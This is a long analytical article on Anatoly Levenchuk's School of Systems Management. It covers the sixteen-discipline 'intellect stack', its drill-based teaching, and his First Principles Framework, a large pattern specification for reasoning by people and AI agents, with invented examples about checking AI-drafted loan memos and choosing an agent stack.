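# Anatoly Levenchuk on Education and Careers in the Age of AI

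## Levenchuk, the School of Systems Management and "Education for the Educated"

Anatoly Levenchuk is a Russian strategy consultant, systems engineer and textbook author. He is the scientific head of the School of Systems Management, which teaches engineers and managers. Since the 2010s he has worked on what he calls education for the educated, a second round of learning for people who already hold degrees. It teaches a set of general thinking disciplines, including logic and mathematics, that he calls the intellect stack. Someone who masters them should cope better with problems that no course covered. Levenchuk had published the core of this by 2020, before AI systems could reason well. The question now is whether such an education is still valuable to people who work alongside software that also copes with new problems.

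### Three decades of consulting

Levenchuk was a consultant long before he was a teacher. According to Ontolog Forum's *Anatoly Levenchuk*, an undated profile that cites a 2023 paper of his, he worked on the first paperless share offerings in Russia in 1990 and 1991, the country's first securities registrar service in 1992, and the first commercial Russian website about the securities market in 1994. He was later chief adviser on the reorganization of Omskenergo, a power company whose break-up served as a pilot for restructuring the national electricity system (1999 to 2000), then architect of a Russian e-government project (2003 to 2005), then principal consultant for a reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry (2008 to 2011). Systems engineering is the discipline of designing something complicated, such as a reactor or a ship, so that parts made by many kinds of specialists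 work together.

The list of firsts reads as if Levenchuk supplied it, and it probably flatters him. The range of industries is more useful, because it shows how a strategy consultant keeps entering fields where everyone else knows more and has to become useful within weeks. The school's teaching text opens with the same problem, in which someone has to make sense of transport operations, banking or IT, and experience in one is little help in the others. Levenchuk's theory of education generalizes from a consultant's working life. This is a reason to take it seriously as a description of a real skill, but it is unclear how much of it applies to someone who spends twenty years in one trade.

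According to Ontolog Forum, he also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. *Левенчук Анатолий*, his speaker page for the Russian software-quality conference SQA Days, lists him as the chapter's director of research. It also says he has spent "the last decade or so" on education, including university courses on systems thinking, their textbooks, and online versions with exercises. His blog, "Лабораторный журнал" ("Laboratory Log"), had run for almost twenty years when the conference wrote the page, and Ontolog Forum reports more than 3,000 subscribers. Levenchuk also uses the blog to get feedback on his work. In Aisystant's *Introduction* to the school's methodology course, he thanks the blog's readers for dozens of comments on the text, along with the INCOSE members with whom he argued at length about the content.

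### The school, its names and its size

The school's Russian name is Школа системного менеджмента (School of Systems Management), but on its English pages it mostly uses the name Aisystant. That name also refers to its online platform, as when the school urges readers of its course texts to take a course "in Aisystant" instead of only reading the book.

Levenchuk's role is clearer than the school's origin. SQA Days and Ontolog Forum both describe him as its scientific head, but neither names a founder, although Ontolog Forum credits him with founding the INCOSE chapter. The claim that he founded the school comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When he asked it in 2025 who he was, it put "Founder of the School of Systems Management" first in its list of what he is known for. He reposted the full answer in *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* ("The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my beloved self").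 He wrote that he was most amused by how the network had padded out his merits, and quoted as an example the model's note to itself to highlight "the educational institutions he founded". He didn't correct the claim that he founded the school, so the post is weak evidence in either direction. He also remarked that after all the "repositionings and rebrandings" his reputation as an educator would soon fade anyway.

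The school is small, with about 120 students on its courses on any day, according to Ontolog Forum, which describes them as engineers and managers who learn "practices for augmenting intelligence" along with their professional subjects. In an undated slide deck for a talk, *Системное мышление в инженерии предприятий* ("Systems Thinking in Enterprise Engineering"), Levenchuk describes the school as fitness for professional thinking, where fitness means readiness to act, and lists its three fields as management, systems engineering and dance. The deck treats dance as a serious subject at the level of higher education and includes "dance thinking" as a separate line in its map of subjects.

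### What the educated have not learned

Levenchuk's book *Образование для образованных 2020* ("Education for the Educated 2020") came out in the summer of 2020, after a course of the same name that May. The description of the book here relies on *Education for educated 2020*, a friendly review by a reader who had followed the blog for years and knew the course material.

The title includes a year because Levenchuk wants to teach the state of the art. The reviewer stresses that "modern" in the book means 2020, as opposed to 2000 or even 2015. By that standard, most of what educated people know is out of date. Clever people wrote good books on psychology, philosophy, management and engineering, but they wrote them long ago. In the slide deck, Levenchuk says that nobody teaches state-of-the-art thinking and that what schools do teach is "antique". He also complains that the curriculum leaves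 out the subjects that would help an adult most. Hardly anyone studies them explicitly, because the current knowledge is scattered across research articles and few people have turned it into textbooks.

Levenchuk identifies those subjects using terms that the school defines in Aisystant's *Intellect Stack and Self-Development Stack*. *Intellect* is the skill of handling unfamiliar problems, such as a new task at work, a new situation in private life, or a new theory or tool to master. An *applied discipline* is knowledge that solves one known class of tasks. The school's examples are accounting and operations management, and the reviewer adds Scrum, a routine for organizing software teams in short cycles. A *transdiscipline* supplies concepts and principles to many other disciplines, as mathematics supplies a language to physics and chemistry. The *intellect stack* is the school's ordered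 list of sixteen transdisciplines.

The book argues that new problems keep appearing, and that even if each had its own applied theory, no one could learn them all. A person can, however, use the transdisciplines to learn the necessary theory quickly when a problem arises. There are far fewer transdisciplines than the thousands of applied disciplines, so an adult with limited time gains more from studying them, and the book selects a handful on that basis. On this view, someone trained in systems thinking who enters an unfamiliar industry already knows to look for the roles, methods, work products and systems that every industry has.

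Most of the steps are easy to accept, but it is doubtful that studying general theories explicitly makes a person faster at acquiring particular ones. The school concedes in a footnote that solving many new problems of any kind also tends to develop intellect, and that development depends on practice as well as theory. If so, an accountant who moves to a different sort of firm every few years may also be training intellect, without any transdiscipline, and the case for the stack depends on how much the theory adds. In the abstract of a 2023 talk on the SQA Days page, Levenchuk argues that people start life at about the same level, at least compared with cats, yet the gap between "a jungle native" and a systems engineer at a billion-dollar start-up can be dramatic. This does not settle the question, because the engineer also has years of applied schooling, colleagues and a computer. The school's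 definition of intellect also concerns unfamiliar problems, and it is not obvious that the engineer would handle those better in the jungle.

The two halves of the complaint are also in some tension, because if everything goes stale within five or ten years, it is unclear why transdisciplines would be worth learning. Levenchuk answers in the slides that kinds of thinking age at different speeds. The thinking of engineers, managers and entrepreneurs changes fast and is full of fashions. Systems thinking and computational thinking change slowly, and rational thinking, with its logical foundations, is the most stable. Aisystant's *The intellectual minimum of a modern person*, one of the school's chapters, also promises that one learns this minimum once and uses it in all projects. Levenchuk's own publishing record fits that promise less well, since his methodology text first appeared in 2013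 and has reached its eighth revision. Perhaps the list of disciplines is stable while the best account of each one changes. That would be a reasonable position, but it means that educated people have to keep studying the updated accounts.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps, instead of only answering questions. The school uses the word "agent" alone more broadly. Aisystant's *Rank and level of mastery* defines an agent as a brain or computer with a human or robot body, together with the tools it works with. By this definition, a person with a laptop is one agent, and so is a robot. People and machines therefore belong to the same category, and judging how capable a person is means judging the person together with their equipment.

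### Person engineering

Levenchuk treats education as a literal kind of engineering. Aisystant's *System thinking as a strong/universal/common* groups person engineering with software engineering and organizational engineering as applied courses. The systems thinking course teaches what any description of a system must contain, and each applied course supplies the specifics for one kind of system: a program, a company, or a person's mastery.

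The school's training builds mastery, which is whatever lets a person perform a role. Its text on rank gives the example of an actor who has the knowledge, skills and abilities to play Prince Hamlet, where the actor is the person and Hamlet is the role. An engineer or a project manager is likewise someone with the mastery for a role. The school uses "personality development" to mean the training of mastery, which is much narrower than what most people would understand by the phrase.

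Levenchuk's slides on enterprise engineering distinguish the system that engineers want to create, the larger system that will use it, and the enabling system that makes it. In education, these are roughly the learner's mastery, the project or firm where the learner works, and the school. But the learner is also part of the enabling system. According to Aisystant's *Features of presenting educational material*, software can take over the teacher's work but not the student's, because a brain learns by repeating operations itself. The school therefore treats being a learner as a role with its own applied practices. Aisystant lists slow systematic reading, thinking through writing, thinking through speech, planning, managing time and leisure, and shaping one's surroundings, and calls conscious command of them a "second literacy".

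To check whether the education works, as an engineer checks a product, someone has to set the requirements. Levenchuk writes in his slides that a system's success, like the system itself, is in the eye of the beholder. An employer may want projects to finish on time, while the employee may want to be able to leave for another industry. Mastery of a known role can at least be checked by giving someone the role and watching them perform it. Intellect is much harder to check, because the test problem has to be new to the learner, it stops being new once the learner has tried it, and a good result means little without a comparable group who skipped the training.

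The school's several definitions of intelligence make matters worse, because each calls for a different test. The reviewer takes intelligence in the 2020 book to mean the ability to grasp a new area quickly, which one could measure in weeks. The 2023 abstract defines it as the skill of solving problems. The course text on presenting material defines it as how far a person can change behaviour after hearing rational arguments, but someone who does this well might still be slow in a new job.

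The school assigns the assessment of mastery to its course "Engineering of Personality". Whatever methods that course uses, the evidence the school offers elsewhere is anecdotal. A student quoted in the text on presenting material had read two versions of the systems thinking textbook, remembered about equally little of each, and found that only the course with exercises "cleared the brain fog". Aisystant adds that everyone who does the exercises reports this, but only one student in ten does them. These students are unusually determined and might well have done better than the other nine under any curriculum. SQA Days also lists a 2020 talk by Sergei Pchelyakov, who used systems methods on a project that was running 20% late at its midpoint and finished it with the schedule shortened by almost 20%. An employer would care about that result, but it comes from a single project and from systems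 engineering and management methods, so it is little evidence of a general ability to handle the unfamiliar.

The school has no doubt that thinking can be taught. Aisystant's *Emergence and division of labor* states, "Of course, it can be taught", and compares the textbook to a manual for riding a bicycle.

### The order of the books

The earliest relevant textbook is *Systems Engineering Thinking* (2013). Levenchuk first taught its material on methods of work at the department of technological entrepreneurship of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and then at the school. According to Aisystant, the current methodology course, also sold as a book by the publisher Ridero, grew out of one part of that textbook. Seven years later, *Education for the Educated 2020* covered systems thinking as one discipline among several. Abstracts for two talks in August and October 2020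 already call the full set of disciplines the "intelligence stack", and by July 2023 Levenchuk was presenting it at a conference of analysts as a numbered list of sixteen.

Person engineering and the intellect stack have since become separate courses. In the school's sequence, "Engineering of Personality" follows systems engineering, and "Intelligence Stack" comes last, after systems management. This is the order in which students take the courses, not necessarily the order in which Levenchuk published the corresponding books. Ontolog Forum's profile, from 2023 or later, lists both education, as "person engineering", and natural and artificial intelligence among the subjects of his textbooks, so both lines of work were in print by then. His most recent large text, *First Principles Framework (FPF)* (Levenchuk, 2026), sets out patterns of disciplined reasoning for people and AI agents together.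 It lists Levenchuk as the author, "with AI-agent assistance".

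## The intellect stack and how it is taught

The word "stack" refers to a pile of paper sheets. According to Aisystant, each discipline in the stack is easier to explain using the ones below it, which are more abstract. The stack is meant for what the school calls problems, situations in which nobody yet knows which method to use. In the school's vocabulary, intellect turns problems into tasks, which have a known method and known resources, so a manager can assign them to someone.

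### The sixteen disciplines, from the bottom up

According to Aisystant's *Composition of thinking methods of the intellect stack*, the lowest discipline is *conceptualization*, which means picking something out from its background and naming it. The school calls a person in this role a poet. *Composure* is the ability to keep attention on the thing once it is named. The school doesn't trust an unaided brain to do this, so it calls the person in this role a cyborg, someone who thinks with at least a pen and paper. *Semantics* separates physical objects, abstract objects such as numbers, and the signs that stand for either. It depends on the other two disciplines, because people can't sort objects they haven't picked out or can't keep in mind.

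*Mathematics* is about how abstract objects behave. *Physics* uses those objects to describe physical ones, and its descriptions must be testable by measurement. The school borrows a remark from the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin that philosophers are free to tell fairy tales and physicists are not. Physics in the stack also includes information theory, which covers how a description comes to exist in ink, on a disk or in a brain. The school also introduces the idea of a system here, meaning a whole with properties that its parts lack, such as a clock's ability to show the time.

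*Concept theory* covers relations, such as being a part of something, and sorting things by likeness. Things can be sorted into strict types, which criticism needs, or around a typical example, which is enough for a metaphor. *Ontology* uses types and relations to model a whole subject and to decide what the model can leave out. Aisystant's *Intellect-Stack and Systems Thinking* gives the example of a bank rule that minors are not granted loans. Anyone who has to put that rule into software must first settle three questions that programming skill doesn't answer: who counts as a minor when a foreign customer's home country sets a different age, which of dozens of similar products are loans, and at what moment the bank has granted one.

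Once a person has a model, they can start to reason with it. *Algorithmics* covers the procedures for computing with a model on any device that can carry them out, including a brain. *Logic* identifies which of these procedures lead from correct premises to conclusions that fit the world. The school's practical rule for logic is that anyone who finds a contradiction should keep thinking before acting. *Rationality* means choosing an action under uncertainty, and its core is decision theory. Aisystant gives the example of a tiger attack, where the victim has about three seconds to decide whether to keep observing, run or fight. *Research* is how people get better explanations. Someone guesses at an explanation, others look for contradictions in it, and experiments test its predictions. Researchers must also state their results in words or formulas that others can check, which in the school's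 view separates research from artistic or religious insight.

*Aesthetics* covers the effect of a made thing on whoever perceives it, including changes in their beliefs and self-image. *Ethics* is about which goals are acceptable. The school's hard cases are conflicts between levels, such as between the survival of a country and that of its people. The school describes conscience as the search for the best compromise across levels. It calls this "contemporary ethics", but it is one moral position among several. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the result would reject the framing. *Rhetoric* is the skill of persuading others to act or to hold back. It draws on ethics, so that speakers do not talk people into harm, and on concept theory, because speakers must translate between strict types and the metaphors that move an audience.

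Once people can reach agreement, they need *methodology* to decide who takes which role, which method each person uses, and whether a better method has appeared. *Systems engineering* is at the top of the stack and draws on all the others. It is the general method of creating and changing systems so that the world improves. The school uses "engineering" broadly, so that medicine is the engineering of human beings, management is the engineering of organizations, and education is person engineering.

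### An invented example: checking loan memos

Suppose an analyst with no banking experience joins a lender where an AI agent drafts the loan memos, the short documents a credit committee uses to decide on loans. The analyst's manager asks whether people should check the memos before the committee reads them.

The analyst begins with ontology, separating three objects that colleagues confuse when they complain about "bad loans". These are the borrower, who is a person or a firm, the loan, which is an agreement that obliges the borrower to repay, and the memo, which is a document that describes both. Each can go wrong without the others. A borrower may lose a job a year after an accurate memo was written, and a memo may misstate the income of someone who still repays in full. Checking memos can only fix errors in memos, so the analyst needs to know how many memos contain an error and what an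 error costs, rather than the bank's default rate, which everyone quotes. Colleagues estimate that 4% of memos contain an error, at a cost of $5,000 each.

The rest is rationality. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.04 × $5,000 = $200 a memo. A check costs $30 and catches 75% of errors, which reduces the expected loss to 0.04 × 0.25 × $5,000 = $50. The total with a check is $80, so the bank should check each memo.

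The answer would change if errors were rare enough. Checking a faulty memo saves an average of 0.75 × $5,000 = $3,750, so a $30 check is worth its price only if more than 0.8% of memos contain an error. If a better AI agent cut the error rate to 0.5%, the expected loss without a check would be $25, less than the price of the check. The analyst can use other parts of the stack, such as research and ethics, to question the inputs. A researcher would ask how anyone knows the 4% error rate, since the bank has no record of errors that nobody noticed, and someone may have to recheck a sample by hand. An ethical analysis would also consider the applicant whom the bank turned down because of a false memo, since the $5,000 covers only the bank's loss.

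The stack deserves only part of the credit here. Any introductory course on decisions teaches the multiplication, and an experienced credit officer would not have confused a default with a drafting error. People who know banking supplied the cost of an error. The stack may have supplied the habit of asking what a number measures, in a field where the analyst had no experience to prompt the question. It is unclear whether people carry such a habit from one field to another, which psychologists call far transfer.

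### How the list changed

An earlier list was much shorter. Systems World Club's *Transdisciplinarity and method*, an undated text from the school's online club, lists the modern transdisciplines as ontology and communication, scientific thinking, computational thinking, systems thinking, praxeology (which the club equates with economics) and ethics. In this scheme, systems thinking rested on ontology and supplied concepts to entrepreneurship, engineering and management. Levenchuk still treated systems thinking as a transdiscipline within the stack in 2020, when the abstracts on SQA Days described a planned summary of "the transdiscipline of systems thinking" and an account of its place in the stack.

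By 2023 systems thinking was no longer on the list of disciplines. Analyst Days' *Intellect stack for engineers and managers*, the abstract of a talk by Levenchuk, lists sixteen, including systems engineering but not systems thinking or economics. The school now describes systems thinking as a set of techniques that combine several disciplines. According to Aisystant's *Conceptual Minimum of a Modern Person*, the term "system" comes from physics, the levels of parts and wholes come from ontology, and the explanation of how one system creates another comes from methodology. Aisystant's *Conclusions of the Section and Main Concepts* goes further and describes systems thinking as the function of an intellect equipped with all sixteen disciplines. The practical effect is small, since the school still teaches an early, separate course on systems thinking. But the list itself changed within about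 three years, as well as the content of the disciplines. Systems World Club warns that people may have to upgrade their fundamental knowledge every five to ten years.

The theory behind the move to physics is probably the one in Levenchuk's *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (2023), which divides systems thinking into three generations. The first began in the 1940s with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, and its thinkers described a system at work in its environment. They already had to divide the system in two ways. For the user, scissors consist of a cutting unit and a handle, while for the factory they consist of two halves and a screw. The second generation came from systems engineering and added the people and organizations that build the system, along with their conflicting interests. It mostly assumed a single pass from design to retirement. The third generation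 adds the continuing evolution of the design.

Levenchuk therefore wants people to keep track of three periods: when a system operates, when its makers build a changed version, and the long run over which they keep changing the design. The paper uses a mechanical crab as an example. In nature, a better claw can only come with a whole new crab, but engineers keep the design outside the crab, so they can test claws in simulation and replace only the claw.

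The paper claims, more ambitiously, that one description should work at every scale, from particles to societies. Levenchuk bases this on the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists tends to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it measures. If that is right, "system" is a term of physics and belongs with physics in the stack. Levenchuk hopes for a shared ontology on this basis but does not report one, and the paper reports no test of whether learners reason better with it. Learners can distinguish operation, construction and redesign without thermodynamics. Aisystant's *Systems Approach 3.0*, a summary for beginners, uses only four principles: the same reasoning at any scale, no special place for humans, evolution on several levels, and development that never ends.

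Aisystant admits that the sixteen disciplines fit together loosely. It chose the set and its order mainly to make teaching easier, and concedes that "how and what specifically supports isn't very clear". In a footnote to its shorter account, it calls the order approximate and the stack a lattice, in which explanations from different disciplines interweave. In some places the dependence runs the other way. Physics and rationality are both below research, although physicists had to do research to learn any physics, and a rational choice needs the models that research supplies.

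The school expects rival stacks to compete with its own, and thinks some may already exist. All of this makes it harder to believe that general ability consists of exactly these sixteen disciplines, or that people must master them in this order, though it isn't a serious objection to using them as a syllabus. A school that dropped aesthetics and brought back economics might do just as well.

### The order of study and who wrote the courses

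In principle, students learn the stack in order, as they learn arithmetic before integrals, but in practice each course draws on several disciplines at once. The program begins with a modeling course whose title appears in English as "Modeling and Coherence", "Modeling and Consistency" and "Modeling and Systematics", apparently all translations of the Russian word for composure. According to Aisystant, students who finish it can tell words from concepts and physical objects from their descriptions, and can keep their attention on an object despite the distractions of the working day. Systems thinking and methodology come next, followed by the engineering and management courses.

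Levenchuk presents this sequence as training in attention. Students learn to direct their attention using an explicit list of types, then to hold it, then to direct it to systems, and then to the work of the people who build those systems. According to the 2023 paper, several hundred people a week were learning this way. This is well above Ontolog Forum's daily figure, so the two figures may measure different things.

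Levenchuk wrote the main systems thinking and methodology texts, but not all of the courses. Aisystant's *Preface* to "Introduction to Systems Thinking", the beginners' course, names its author as Tseren Tserenov, "founder, and managing partner of Aisystant". This is better evidence of who founded the school than Gemini's answer about Levenchuk. The summary of third-generation systems thinking for beginners refers readers to the "Systems Thinking" course for more detail, so it is probably also part of Tserenov's course. A colleague may therefore have written some of the plainest statements of Levenchuk's ideas.

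### Practice until it is automatic

Aisystant's *States of a student in the course of learning thinking* describes five states. Students realize that they lack a skill, become interested in it, become informed about it, understand it, and master it. An informed student can retell the textbook. To reach understanding, students do many short, similar exercises, which the school calls the "sergeant method". Systems World Club's *The Stages of Training to Think*, an earlier version of the same text, mentions about 200 such exercises with automatic checking.

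In one exercise, Peter wants to start buying a system's functional parts, while Elena says that people buy structural parts. Elena is right. A factory can buy a screw for a pair of scissors, for example, but cannot buy the "cutting unit" as a separate piece. The wrong answers are designed to trap students by matching common sense. The school took this idea from physics tests designed to identify students who can apply Newton's third law but still believe that a table does not push back on a finger. One student said he felt "rage" during the exercises because his first answer kept being wrong.

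Aisystant grants that people who have merely memorized the textbook do well on these exercises. It also grants that understanding something in physics "does not make you smarter in other tasks", which is awkward for a school that puts physics in its stack. It holds that mastery comes only from real projects, where nobody has stated the problem. If the boss is yelling, for example, a student has to work out whether the boss is acting as an operations manager worried about deadlines or as an engineer worried about requirements, because each calls for a different reply. Yet Aisystant's *Temptation of complexity* calls corporate IT projects and human agents the worst place for a beginner to start, and recommends the furniture in a room or a single computer. Engineers and managers who take the course to deal with an organization will have to put that off.

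Most of the work is writing. Aisystant's *Transition to the use of thinking* puts the rule as "if you don't write - you don't think", and students usually write in tables. Each table involves three levels. At the loan office, a cell might contain one particular memo, the column heading would be "loan memo", and the analyst would keep in mind that a loan memo is a work product, something that a person in some role made by some method. The analyst never writes down that last level, but uses it as a reminder to ask who made the memo and how. Aisystant expects an hour of such modeling for every ten minutes of reading. It also wants students to write short essays on their own ideas instead of summaries, which it considers useless.

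The course text is deliberately repetitive, and it uses strings of synonyms where most textbooks would define one term, because people at work will not use the textbook's words. Aisystant cites experiments in which students learned better when different kinds of examples were mixed together. Those experiments are not evidence that loose terminology helps, and it may confuse some readers.

The drill aims at fluency, because a student who needs three days to fill in a table, rather than five minutes, will not use tables at work. This fits oddly with a definition of intellect as skill with the unfamiliar, since drill makes people quick at what they have already met. Aisystant replies, in effect, that most new situations are new only on the surface, and that those needing a truly new way of thinking are "rare exceptions". That is plausible for a move from transport to banking. But a person fluent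 in one set of types may see those types everywhere, including in the rare cases where a different description would work better and intellect matters most.

### Slow reading and logged hours

The school keeps its self-development practices, the learner's "second literacy", separate from the stack. *Knowledge base on self development practices* lists eight of them, including forming a personal strategy, and says the work should leave visible traces, such as documents and progress trackers.

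Students in Tserenov's course read each of its seven sections slowly over a week, preferably every day, and write eight drafts for the school's online club. They set aside 10 to 15 hours a week for two months and log the hours they spend. Aisystant tells them to count meeting the planned hours as their first success, since results at work come later. This may well keep people going, but logged hours measure effort and can't show whether anyone thinks better.

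At that pace, the course takes roughly 90 to 130 hours. Aisystant compares learning systems thinking to learning a foreign language, and says reaching an advanced level takes 600 hours for a language like English and 2,200 for one like Chinese. By that comparison, someone who finishes the introductory course is still a beginner.

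## AI agents in the school's work and the First Principles Framework, 2023 to 2026

The school added AI to its theory before it did anything visible with AI in its teaching. In 2022 Levenchuk revised his systems thinking course to drop the assumption that a rational agent must be a single human. By December 2023 Aisystant described systems thinking as the same skill whether a person, an AI agent or an organization does the thinking. But none of the seven courses in its sequence was about working with AI agents, and it announced none. It mentioned AI mainly as a new class of systems that graduates might go on to study, along with youth subcultures.

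### Who checks the students' work

Feedback on the students' work comes mostly from people. The online course gives the author's answers to many of its questions. In Aisystant's *Homework Assignment*, students publish a draft on the school's blog and comment on drafts by two classmates, paying attention to how each classmate models the world. Neither the homework nor the course text mentions an AI tutor. Software checks the drill exercises automatically, which requires no AI if it only compares a student's choice with a stored answer.

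People also seem to have written and translated the courses. For the ninth rewriting of the systems thinking text, which roughly doubled its length, Levenchuk thanks a proofreader, a colleague who helped debug the ontology, and many teachers and students, but no AI system. *Introduction to Systems Thinking* is a shared workspace that seems to be for translating the beginners' course into English. It includes a term base and is labeled "upwork", a marketplace for freelancers. The freelancers may have used machine translation. The course text dates from 2023, so the school may have added AI to its teaching since then.

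### From "operating system" to "pattern language"

Levenchuk's own use of AI is easier to establish, because he credits it at the top of FPF, which he publishes on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. In September 2025 he listed himself as primary author "with LLM assistance", meaning help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In March 2026 he changed the credit to "with AI-agents assistance". An agent can edit files itself, so the new wording may reflect a different way of working, but readers can't tell from either credit which passages a model drafted or how carefully Levenchuk checked them.

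The September version was a single document of 37,534 lines with the subtitle "An Operating System for Thought". By December Levenchuk had removed the word "stable" from its status line and added that working projects already used it. He called it an "eternal alpha" throughout, alpha being the stage at which software is too unfinished for general release. In April 2026 he still presented FPF as an operating system for thought, now for "mixed human/AI teams". By June, *First Principles Framework (FPF) Readme* (Levenchuk, 2026) instead described it as a "standards-style pattern language".

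The new name is more modest and more accurate, because an operating system runs programs, while FPF is a text that does nothing until a person or a model reads it. A pattern language, an idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, is a catalogue of named solutions to recurring problems. "Standards-style" refers to the vocabulary of technical standards, such as "may", "should" and "must". FPF itself changed less than its name. Levenchuk had already described it as a pattern language in September 2025, and its short description on GitHub still used the term "operating system" in July 2026.

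The text also changes much faster than a standard would. Forgeplan's *How to start using FPF*, a guide from an outside software project, reports edits nearly every day and advises regular users to reload the file daily. Standards bodies normally freeze each edition so that two firms citing a clause refer to the same words. A team that cites an FPF pattern in a decision record would need to note the date of its copy.

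### One pattern, part by part

In *Preface (non-normative)*, the introduction to the specification, Levenchuk describes each pattern as a contract. The *problem frame* is the situation in which the pattern applies, and the *problem* is what goes wrong there. The *forces* are the conflicting demands, and the *solution* is what to do or produce. The last part is a *conformance checklist*, which someone else can use to judge whether the result follows the pattern.

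Pattern F.18, the Name Card, is one of the easiest to follow. It applies when people in some setting have to refer to a thing reliably, but the candidate names mislead because they already mean something else or suggest the wrong kind of thing. A familiar name is easier to understand but brings old associations. Levenchuk's solution is a card that records the thing, the setting, the candidates, the rejected candidates, the reasons and the conditions for reopening the choice. A reviewer can then check the card for gaps instead of arguing about whether the name sounds right.

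Forgeplan tried F.18 on a training program for engineering managers that had replaced classes with internships on the participants' own projects. Forgeplan doesn't name the program, but it sounds much like Levenchuk's school. The participants disliked the word "intern", so the prompt asked a chatbot what to call "former students", which could mean graduates or the people the program used to call students. The chatbot proposed "studio resident", marked "intern" as risky because it suggests unpaid labor, and stated that the new name applies only while the program lasts. This limit resolves the ambiguity, which a bare list of names would probably have left. The benefit is small, and a short request for names, reasons and limits might have produced it without any specification.

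### From a vague question to a decision record

Levenchuk illustrates the whole framework with a platform team that asks whether to buy, fine-tune or build an "agent stack", roughly the models and tools on which a product's AI agents run. Forgeplan's *FPF*, an introduction for newcomers, describes a meeting about much the same question. After two hours of discussion, everyone leaves satisfied. The next morning the product manager starts looking at vendors, the lead engineer thinks they agreed to fine-tune a model, and the director thinks they agreed to build their own.

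The team begins by naming the objects. The product, the agent stack and the people who will change the stack are different things, so anyone who complains that "it's too slow" has to specify which one. The meaning of a word also depends on the setting in which it is used. In another of Forgeplan's examples, "user" means a customer with an account in marketing (10,000 users), a database row in the backend (6,000) and an open ticket in support (800). Levenchuk calls each setting a *bounded context*. A team that carries a word from one context to another has to write down how the meanings correspond and what the translation loses.

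The team also lists the alternatives and agrees on criteria for comparing them before scoring them. Levenchuk suggests cost, latency, controllability, safety, maintainability and time to first use. He distinguishes between ideas worth keeping on file, options still under consideration, a published shortlist and the choice itself, which meetings tend to merge. The missing evidence is whatever test result would justify a commitment. The team then records whether it has decided to choose an option, reject one or run a test first. Engineers, managers and safety reviewers each get a version for their own purposes, but the reasoning is the same in each.

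Levenchuk's example gives no cost, test result or winner, so it shows the form of the output but little about its quality. In an invented entry, the team might write that it will try the leading vendor's product on 500 past customer requests, buy it if at least 475 answers pass review, and otherwise reopen the comparison, with the result valid until the vendor changes its model. Any competent manager would list options and criteria, but fewer would record that the team had decided to test the product and had not yet agreed to buy it, which is what the three people in Forgeplan's scene needed to know.

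### How far to trust a claim

Levenchuk gives each claim three ratings, written ⟨F, G, R⟩. F is formality, or how rigorously the claim is stated. G is scope, or the situations it applies to. R is reliability, or how well the evidence supports it. When claims combine, the whole is only as reliable as the least reliable claim. If the case for a vendor depends on three claims with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its reliability is 0.3, whereas the average would be 0.7.

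Forgeplan's objection that averages overstate the case is right, but the weakest link can overstate it too. If R is a probability and the conclusion needs every claim to be true, the chance that they all hold can't exceed the smallest R and is usually lower. For ten independent claims at 0.9 each, the weakest link is 0.9, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The rule understates the case when several claims independently support the same conclusion, since adding weak supporting evidence to strong evidence shouldn't lower confidence. It works best for identifying which claim to check first.

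FPF also gives evidence an expiry date. This helps a team choosing AI tools, because last year's benchmark results may be for a model the vendor no longer sells.

### What FPF takes from the intellect stack

The loan analyst in the earlier example had to separate a borrower, a loan and a memo. Levenchuk makes that kind of separation a general rule, which he calls *strict distinction*. In Forgeplan's account, the rule separates six things: a system, a role, the description of a method, the method as people practise it, a plan, and the work that took place. Someone who complains that "the tester isn't working" may mean any of three things, each calling for a different conversation: that nobody has the role, that the plan leaves no time for testing, or that the tests took place but the results never reached the team.

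Conceptualization, the lowest discipline in the stack, corresponds to a pattern in the framework for preserving a vague cue before anyone can state a problem. Research appears as a cycle of guesses and tests, and systems engineering as a large group of patterns on architecture. *Preface Catalog*, a list of the introduction's headings, includes a heading on thinking through writing, a rule the school teaches its students.

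Ethics and persuasion are less prominent. Levenchuk gave ethics its own part of FPF in September 2025, but none of the fifteen practical-use cards he had added to the introductory readme by July 2026 is about ethics, aesthetics or rhetoric. Each card leads from a common project question to suitable patterns. A team that started with the cards could compare its options carefully without asking whom the project might harm, unless someone made harm one of the criteria.

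FPF is new mainly in its form. The stack is a syllabus whose results are habits in a student's head, while FPF patterns have identifiers and prescribed outputs that other people or programs can inspect. Levenchuk also covers AI agents directly, with a pattern for planning an agent's use of tools within a budget. He adds a method of searching for options that are new and varied as well as good. He connects this to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise.

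A skeptic could use that lesson to argue against FPF, which is a very large body of hand-built advice about reasoning. If training alone teaches models to distinguish a plan from a result, FPF adds little. Levenchuk holds that stronger AI will still need it, because a project still has to settle who may rely on an answer, when a claim is out of date and what work is authorized. His argument is convincing for authorization, which reasoning can't supply, but less so for outdated claims, which a good model might notice by itself.

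### Seven megabytes of specification

According to Forgeplan, the specification had reached seven megabytes and roughly 3,195 headings by May 2026, including "U.RelationalPrecisionRestorationSuite". Forgeplan describes the specification as "written for itself, not for someone coming in cold".

Levenchuk answers that nobody needs to read all of FPF. He presents it as a reference work, tells readers to start from a question in their own project, and offers the readme as the entry point. He also concedes that FPF is probably too heavy for a small task where feedback is quick and easy to get. This is a reasonable defense of the length, since people don't read dictionaries from start to finish either. It doesn't help much with the difficulty, because the readme is also hard to understand. For example, an engineer who opens the card on working documents will read that "RSIR stops at pattern selection,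 reduced-use source labeling, or a blocker".

People can use FPF without a computer to guide how they write and review notes, but the full file is better suited to machines. Levenchuk advises anyone with an AI assistant to attach or index the file, ask for help in plain language, and use FPF's pattern names only when they make the reasoning more precise. FPF Reference, a site that tracks the specification, offers a wiki for people and a server that software can query. Forgeplan describes FPF as an instruction for the model that users don't need to master. The seven-megabyte file contains about 1.75 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, at roughly four characters per token. An assistant that can't hold that much at once has to search the file and work from extracts.

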